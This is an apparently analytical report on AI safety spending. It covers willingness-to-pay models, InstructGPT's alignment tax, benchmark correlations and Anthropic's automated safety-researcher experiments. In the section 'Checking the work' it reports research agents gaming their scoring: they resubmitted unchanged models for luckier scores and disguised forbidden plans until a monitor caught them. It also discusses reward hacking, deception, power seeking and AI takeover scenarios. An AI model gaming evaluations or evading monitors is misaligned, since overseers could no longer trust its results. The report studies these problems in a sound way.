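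The amount people would pay for safety can also exceed what researchers can usefully spend. The paper's 15.8 percent would be about $4.7 trillion a year, more than four times what Epoch AI expects the whole world to invest in AI chips and data centres in 2026. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP, so even Jones's lower figure would roughly match it. Because researchers are scarce, part of such a sudden increase would go to higher pay. This would transfer money from taxpayers to researchers, so the country as a whole would lose less than the amount budgeted, but it would also get less research.

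Jones's function depends on total spending, so a dollar spent in the last year has the same effect as a dollar spent in the first. If researchers need years of earlier results to build on, money that arrives late will achieve less. Li Gan's model, discussed later in this report, lets safety knowledge accumulate over time.

Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. Many proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI or how fast they build it. If the best protection is to develop AI more slowly, its cost is the income people forgo, which a research budget doesn't measure.

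Some readers have turned Jones's percentages into a funding gap. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post written with the help of AI, gives the range as 1 to 8 percent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. If the lower figure is right, the upper one should be about $2.3 trillion. "More than 3 OOMs" means a factor of over 1,000, so current spending would have to be below $290 million at the low end of the range. By the previous section's estimate, Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost more than twice that in 2026. A larger problem is that a gap between spending and willingness to pay doesn't show that more spending would reduce the risk. The post extends Jones's result to total budgets without adding evidence about ξ.

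### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks that fall on one person at a time, such as buying a safer car. Jones applies it to an event that would kill everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that this treats the loss of humanity as the sum of individual losses of life, which may not match what societies will pay to prevent extinction.

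Judith Chevalier tests this with asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilisation. She puts the risk of a collision fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million per year. About 1.4 of that comes from asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and 1 from smaller ones that hit the country. NASA began serious work on deflection in 2015 and changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. A generous estimate of the spending is $3 billion, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per life for a population of 340 million, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

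Her estimate probably understates the value somewhat, because an asteroid that destroys one city would not kill all Americans. The same calculation gives about $1.2 million if only the larger asteroids count. That is still far below the value agencies use for road safety, even though in a 2023 survey only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

The low spending has several possible explanations, with different implications for AI. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, in which case Jones's valuation is too high. Or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, in which case the valuation can be right and governments are spending too little. Chevalier accepts that Jones may have the correct benchmark for what governments should spend, but her evidence concerns what they are likely to spend.

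She adds that each country has a reason to free-ride on what others spend. The American government can give Americans the first doses of a vaccine it buys, but research that prevents extinction protects everyone, and Americans are only about 4 percent of the people who benefit. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. The problem is harder with AI, because a country that holds back its own developers may give others a chance to profit from going faster.

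Lashkari also objects that Jones treats the probabilities as known. A cautious government might instead consider a range of plausible probabilities and plan for the worst case. It would then spend more if it were unsure how large the risk is, but less if it were unsure whether research works, because in the worst case the money achieves nothing. Governments face both uncertainties with AI, so caution alone doesn't determine whether they should spend more or less.

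Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley defend the general approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great weight to the lives of future people, often justify such spending by the enormous number of people who might one day exist. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that a democratic government can't adopt it as policy.

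Jones reaches the same view by the same method, but in the corrected model the argument is less secure for AI than either paper suggests. At a 1 percent risk and with Jones's baseline effectiveness, the interests of living people justify no spending, but giving weight to a single future generation justifies a large programme. An ordinary cost-benefit case therefore needs a higher risk or better returns on the first dollars, and both are disputable.

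### Weighing growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the growth that AI could bring. This analysis includes the benefit of capability, which the 2025 model leaves out.

Lashkari illustrates the logic with an example in which each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People should stop using it when a year of life becomes worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1 percent risk then exceeds the gain from 10 percent growth. Lashkari puts the value of a year of life today at about six times consumption. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, that multiple rises by one with every ten years of this growth, so people would keep using the AI for 40 years.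 By then the accumulated chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent, the figure Jones reports in his slides.

If people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, they reach the stopping point much sooner, and the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less. But if AI also cures diseases and halves the death rate, even these people should accept a risk of about 25 percent, because it makes little difference to them whether they die from cancer or from AI.

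This affects the comparison between safety and capability, because capability spending that speeds up medicine also saves lives, so its benefits can partly be measured in the same unit as those of safety spending. Neither paper, however, models a funder's choice between the two. The first varies how much AI people use and holds the annual risk fixed, while the second varies safety spending and takes the arrival of AI as given.

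### Asking what a programme must achieve

Another approach, break-even analysis, avoids guessing how effective research is by calculating how much good a programme must do to justify its cost. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies this method to a large national research programme. According to Society Speaks' discussion page about the study, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study examines whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

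The method also works for harms less extreme than extinction, so people could support a programme without agreeing on the chance of extinction. Suppose AI failures cost the country $50 billion a year. A $10 billion programme would break even if it prevented 2 percent of those losses for ten years.

At Jones's value of $10 million a life and a population of 340 million, the same $10 billion programme would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction itself by about 3 in a million. On his baseline curve, it would reduce the risk by only about 1.2 in a million. If AI safety research were as cost-effective as asteroid defence is on Chevalier's estimate, the same money would reduce the risk by about 40 in a million, and the benefits would be more than ten times the cost. Asteroid defence has an advantage, though, because its target is a known object and researchers can measure whether it moved.

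## InstructGPT and the overlap between alignment and capability

Jones had to guess how effective safety research is. InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is one of the few cases where a developer measured the benefit of alignment work and compared it with the cost of a larger model. OpenAI described it as the first use of its alignment research in its product. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) concluded that further aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. But the alignment work was a good investment largely because it improved the product, so it is hard to say how much of the return belongs to safety.

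### The three training steps

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help make the model better at following instructions.

They began by writing good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of a further set of prompts. A separate reward model learned from these rankings to give every answer a score, r. Its training assumes that the chance of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B is

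1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance and a lead of two points means 88 percent. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts and adjusted itself to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it close to the imitation-trained version, because a model that chases an imperfect score too hard tends to find answers that score well and are bad. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

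### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

OpenAI tuned models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and asked contractors to compare their answers to prompts from new customers. The contractors preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 135 times as many. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose the tuned one 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

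Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Imitation training on the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. The ratio is

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 = 1.8 percent.

This leaves out the contractors' pay and the researchers' time. Jan Leike, one of the project's two team leads, guesses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that total development costs were 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's, roughly three to eleven times the share based on compute alone.

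The 1.8 percent is also an average over the first serious attempt at tuning. Another 65 petaflop/s-days of pretraining would have lengthened GPT-3's training by 1.8 percent and probably changed the model little, so the first investment in tuning did more for customers. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure what a second investment of the same size would have added.

The raters were mostly judging usefulness. Nearly half the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, and many of the rest were requests for ideas or answers to questions. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. It was more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic. Tests of social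 bias showed no improvement.

This pattern follows from the training, in which contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user even when a request might be harmful. The paper concedes that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues more generally that work promoting alignment in one sense can undermine it in another.

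None of this measures the risk of a catastrophe, which is what Jones's formula needs. The paper acknowledges that work on current models doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. An 85 percent preference rate can't be converted, even roughly, into a reduction in extinction risk. The argument that InstructGPT lowered that risk has to rely on later research, since several proposals for supervising more capable AI include RLHF.

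### The alignment tax

The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the term as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with leaving it unaligned. In the InstructGPT experiments, the tax was a drop in scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word prediction on web text into the reinforcement learning. The tuned model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but remained behind on translation and two reading tests. A stronger penalty for straying from the imitation-trained model worked less well. However, the added web text may bring back some of the behaviour that tuning was meant to remove.

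Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If an aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it gets two attempts at every task, its alignment tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax should be 30 percent, although Leike's post gives 40. This measure expresses the tax in money, unlike benchmark scores. Alignment also imposes a tax in time. The InstructGPT work took about nine months, which later fell to three as OpenAI reused its code and data.

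Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or more capable rival. Ouyang and colleagues likewise worry that a high tax gives people an incentive to use unaligned models. Companies can agree to accept a tax, or be required to, but a method without one needs no agreement. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the untuned model, so for them the tax was negative, which explains much of why such tuning spread.

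### The dispute over speeding up AI

A negative tax means the safety method has made the product better, which some safety researchers see as a drawback. They argue that more useful AI earns more money, which pays for more capable AI and leaves less time to solve the harder safety problems. Paul Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, answers this objection in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

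Christiano thinks that simple imitation of good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that somebody would have developed RLHF for profit as it became more valuable. Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI, so their accidental contribution should be a small part of the total. Christiano's "wild" guess is that all of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He adds that holding back useful methods would hide how capable the models already were and lead to a more abrupt jump later, which would cancel most of the delay.

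OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* attributes most of its success to RLHF and compares the chatbot's effect on the race between companies to an extra $10 billion of capability investment. Commenters who replied credit the convenient chat interface, free access and the public's surprise at how far language models had come. Two earlier OpenAI models offer a partial test, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and used reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. Commenters disagree about how much better text-davinci-003 was, and it may have differed in other ways, such as its training data.

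The two sides' numbers are closer than their tone suggests. The critic guesses that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion adds 2 to 5 percent. One respondent estimates that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thinks the effect per dollar could be three to five times that of ordinary AI investment, since more of this money went directly towards general-purpose AI. If Anthropic spends roughly $700 million a year on safety compute, as estimated earlier, each week lost would cost it about $13 million of safety research. RLHF's contribution to safety could plausibly be worth more or less than that, and nobody in the exchange offers a measurement of it.

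Another commenter points out that if companies would have developed RLHF without the safety researchers, the researchers deserve little blame for the added capability and little credit for the added safety. Christiano's side replies that doing something sooner matters. That is right, but it also applies to both effects. If the research brought RLHF forward by a year, commercial use of RLHF and work on the problems it can't fix both started a year earlier.

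Safety work can also affect whether a company releases a system. Suppose a company plans to release a system only if it thinks the chance of a disaster is below 5 percent, and research lowers that chance from 8 percent to 4 percent. If the company would otherwise have held the system back, the research has exposed the public to a new 4 percent risk. If the company or a less careful rival would have released the system at 8 percent anyway, the research has halved the risk. Which case applies depends more on competition between developers than on the research.

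### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues measured the overlap directly. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of test results along which the models differ most. The score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are exactly reversed, with the most capable model being the least safe.

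| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, judged by likely human preference | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% |
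| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −46% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation could depend as much on the formula used for scoring as on the subject being tested. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 96 percent correlation with capability on one standard measure and 20 percent on another.

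OpenAI tested InstructGPT with a preference test similar to MT-Bench and also reported TruthfulQA scores. The tuned models scored higher than untuned models of the same size, so model size doesn't explain InstructGPT's gains. But a company can also raise similar scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

They also conclude that a problem that shrinks as models grow needs less outside funding than one that persists or gets worse. On their figures, this favours research on sycophancy, jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge over research on ethical knowledge. The correlations shouldn't be treated as returns, though, because a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and a problem that scale will eventually solve can do harm in the meantime.

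### Measurements in newer models

Since 2024, developers have released "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and the alignment tax has returned with them. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe. Further safety training restored its safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training the model to refuse outright made it safer than training it to reason about safety, but reduced accuracy more. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning in the Qwen3 models improved accuracy on ordinary questions but weakened alignment.

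The alignment tax varies widely between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compared two small open models before and after strong alignment.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 → 65.5 | 56.4 → 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 54.3 → 61.1 |

For each point gained on TruthfulQA, Qwen lost about 3.6 points in mathematics and Llama lost about 0.3. Yet across Ren and colleagues' 26 models, TruthfulQA scores rose with capability. A correlation across models therefore doesn't predict how a particular kind of training will affect one of them.

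*Safety Tax* describes the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but only for training that teaches reasoning first and safety afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a different recipe that aims to preserve general ability by selecting training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding safe behaviour that a program can verify. InstructGPT's tax also looked worse before the researchers changed the recipe. Much of the newer evidence comes from models smaller than GPT-3, so it provides little information about the tax on the largest commercial systems.

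The overlap between safety and capability scores has also become harder to summarise. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, so the apparent trade-off was an accident of the small sample. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is still not a large sample.

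*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability usually rank models alike, while those for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often don't. The study doesn't take this as proof of bad design, since safety may consist of many separate properties. Safety scores are also hard to compare between models of different strength. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design a weapon. A safety team's score could therefore fall as models become more capable, even if its methods improved every year.

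### Counting the same dollar twice

Spillover changes the comparison of returns from the first section. Let s be the value of the harm that a dollar of safety work prevents, apart from any effect through capability. Let c be the number of dollars of ordinary capability investment that would produce the same gain in capability, and v the net value to society of one such dollar. The safety dollar is then worth

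s + cv,

and it beats a capability dollar if s + cv is greater than v.

InstructGPT's preference results suggest that c was well above 1 for the first investment in tuning, because no similar sum spent on scale would have pleased customers as much. If c is 3 and v is $2, a dollar spent on tuning is worth $6 even if it prevents no harm, compared with $2 for a dollar spent on capability. If faster AI progress does more harm than good, so that v is −$0.50, the same dollar has to prevent more than $1.50 of harm to be worth spending. The experiment doesn't show which case holds, because it measured neither s nor v.

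Accounts such as Anthropic's hide this overlap by counting each dollar as either safety or capability spending. Reclassifying a project changes neither s nor c. Li Gan's model of moving compute into safety research quantifies the loss from not knowing whether spillover exists.

Companies also have their own reasons to pay for work with a high c, so an outside funder who pays first may only make it happen sooner. Work with a low c is less likely to happen without outside money, but if it lowers performance, companies may decline to use the results. An outside funder would therefore do best with research that companies would not pay for but could adopt with little loss of performance.

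## Anthropic's 2026 test of automated safety researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents could train a known fault out of a model in about two days. This is a narrower version of the work OpenAI's researchers did on InstructGPT, which took them about nine months. If such automation works more widely, safety funders could buy research directly instead of competing for a small number of trained people.

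In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported on agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that were given ten faults to mitigate, all with existing public tests. Two earlier projects were similar. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The August study covers more faults and includes enough detail for a rough estimate of costs.

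### What the agents did

For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked a small model with much room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and code. They knew the names of the tests but never saw the questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read their code and blocked methods that broke the rules.

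Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the share of the gap that a method closed is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress: closing 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another gives 30 percent, not 50. If any test fails to improve, the overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

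The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives these results for the best method on each fault.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states things it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
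| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
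| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents didn't know about. The fixes still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour for almost every fault when tested with Petri, an auditing tool that uses one AI model to provoke misbehaviour in another over several turns of conversation.

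Instruction-following scores fell after the fixes for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, so Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The methods still passed the capability check because, with only 200 questions, it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The later version of the paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

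### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and people had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea and scored it as they had scored the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved every test and passed the capability check.

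For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20 percent on average. But this compares the best of about 150 attempts in each run with the average of the researchers' single attempts. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly 60 to 70 percent of the gap. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly.

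Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues add that picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas. They propose that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

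In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 did not. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents didn't need a researcher to set their direction. They may still have depended on human ideas, since every run began with a survey of published research.

### The cost of a fix

The paper says that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid the researchers. It doesn't give the price of the chips or a total cost. Running five agents for 48 hours costs at most

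5 × 48 × $4 = $960.

The agents proposed about 160 methods per fault. Training and testing could each take up to 30 minutes per method, so these would need up to 160 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for an H200, the chips add $480 per fault, which brings the total to $1,440. Six of the ten runs closed at least half the gap. If only those count as successes, the cost per success is $2,400.

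An accurate cost estimate would need the actual chip price and running times, the cost of the agents that surveyed the literature, checked code and graded answers, and the staff time to build the system and its tests. Staff time could easily be the largest item. The researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand for every test they considered. If preparing the tests for one fault took a researcher two weeks, that would add about $12,000 at $150 an hour.

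Larger models also cost more to fix. In two further runs, 12 agents worked for a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Each agent had eight H100 chips, so a run used about 16,000 chip-hours. At the same assumed price, the chips would cost about $48,000 and the agents about $8,000.

### How quickly the returns fell

Chen and colleagues scored these longer runs on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards improvement across many behaviours. On the smaller model, the best score was 17.1 after one day and 21.6 after seven, so the first day produced about 79 percent of the week's gain. On the larger model, the best score rose from 20.2 after one day to 38.7 by the third, but 112 further attempts over the next 80 hours did not improve it.

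In the main experiment too, scores reached about 80 percent of their final value in the first quarter of a run. The later gains made even less difference in the Petri audits, which rate harmful behaviour from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method lowered this to 2.5, and the best method lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that returns may be logarithmic, but the tests or the small models may also have reached their limits. They audited only four methods for each of two faults, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

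When returns on one fault fall, a funder can move on to another, as long as there are more faults with good tests. Li Gan's model, covered in the next section, includes diminishing returns to safety compute as a whole.

Some of the remaining gains required making the model less useful. One method scored 48.0 on the smaller model, more than twice the winning score, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. This is an alignment tax like the one seen with InstructGPT.

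### Replacing scarce researchers with compute

Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, a shortage that agents could ease. In the first section's example, only a tenth of each extra safety dollar became additional research, which lowered the break-even factor from 100 to 10. If half of each extra dollar went to agents and chips, and all of that half became equally useful research, the total would be 55 cents per dollar, including 5 cents from the other half, and the factor would rise to 55. A laboratory can also reassign chips much faster than it can train researchers. Anthropic may already be substituting agents for researchers in safety work, since safety's share of compute was about 12 percent in AI-driven research and 6 percent in research overall.

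For this to keep working, agents must be able to improve models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap in a Petri audit covering the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

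The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure shouldn't be read as a financial return, because the agent improved its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, while production training must address many problems besides these ten. The study also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

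### Faster capability research

The same agents can also work on capability. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents beat human experts at optimising small language models. If automation doubles k for both safety and capability, the comparison between them doesn't change. Safety gains ground only if a shortage of researchers was limiting safety more than capability. This is plausible, because capability research could already turn a lot of money into progress by buying chips.

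Chen and colleagues give a reason why automation could speed up capability research more than safety research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took about half an hour of training. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Experiments on that behaviour would be slow and expensive, whereas feedback on capability is easier to get.

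### Faults without a test

The agents need a score to improve, and a narrow one can mislead them. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2 percent and −12 percent, so the model got slightly worse on the second. Using several tests at once fixed much of this problem, as the results on the unseen tests show.

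However, the researchers chose those unseen tests to probe the same underlying behaviour in a new setting. For example, they kept lying under pressure separate from lying on instruction, because the two may need different fixes. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a fix can carry over to new examples of a known fault, but little evidence about faults that nobody has identified.

### Research questions without a score

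Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less structured research. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the original authors to grade the answers. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables has become less accurate on new data.

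The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's main experiment. For each question, they had six days and $3,000 for running Claude, plus money for chips. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to deal with a software bug, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

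The agents began with sensible ideas but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the second project, they concluded from a few failed detectors that no detector of that kind could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Neither project used half of its $3,000 budget, so a larger one would probably not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the full amount in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. A lack of good judgement seems to have limited this kind of research more than a lack of compute did.

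Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team plans further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### Checking the work

When a paper is rejected, people at least know that the research failed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then mistakenly believe a dangerous system was safe and release it. This could happen even if the agents weren't attempting sabotage, because much alignment research involves questions with no clear test of success.

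Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing faults that already had tests, but they still had to watch for cheating. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the tests' format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results. The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation itself.

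Human checking would quickly cost more than the agents. If a researcher spent 15 minutes reading each of the 1,601 methods, the work would take about 400 hours and cost $60,000, compared with at most $9,600 for the agents. Reading only the ten winners would take an afternoon, which is enough if the scores are trustworthy. Without a reliable score, somebody has to examine the reasoning behind each result. If a project needs six months of experiments and four months of checking, agents that finished the experiments instantly would make it only 2.5 times faster. Beyond that point, money would do more good spent on better tests and faster checking than on more agents.

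## Li Gan's model of moving compute into safety research

Whether people or agents do the work, extra compute for safety research has to come from chips that a laboratory would otherwise use to serve customers or do capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a preprint dated November 2026, Li Gan of Texas A&M University works out which source involves the smaller loss, measuring both in services to customers. Jones took the arrival of AI as given, but in Gan's model a cut to capability research delays it, and the delay has both drawbacks and benefits.

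### The AI Futures Project's example

The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals that a group of AI forecasters wrote in about a week. One proposal would require leading developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Developers would have to publish nearly all of their safety work, so a company that disguised capability research as safety research would be sharing it with rivals. Another proposal would limit the existential risk that each company creates, perhaps to 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors.

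The AI Futures Project illustrates where such a limit might lie with an imagined takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower the chance to 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, which the group thinks would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The group says it is highly uncertain about these numbers, which are judgments rather than estimates from data, and offers them only as an example.

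Gan builds the model on them, treating 75 percent as the top of a range. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is as fast as Anthropic's spending grew in the year to mid-2026, and that at full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent.

### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It grows at the rate

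dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the laboratory's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) measures how productive that research is when a model of capability F helps with it, and in the scenario it rises tenfold. Because of the square root, halving x slows research to 71 percent of its previous pace, not to 50 percent.

The delay follows from adding up the research done so far. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, and the research completed by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed the laboratory finishes at month 18, after 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units. With half the share, it finishes when

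0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83,

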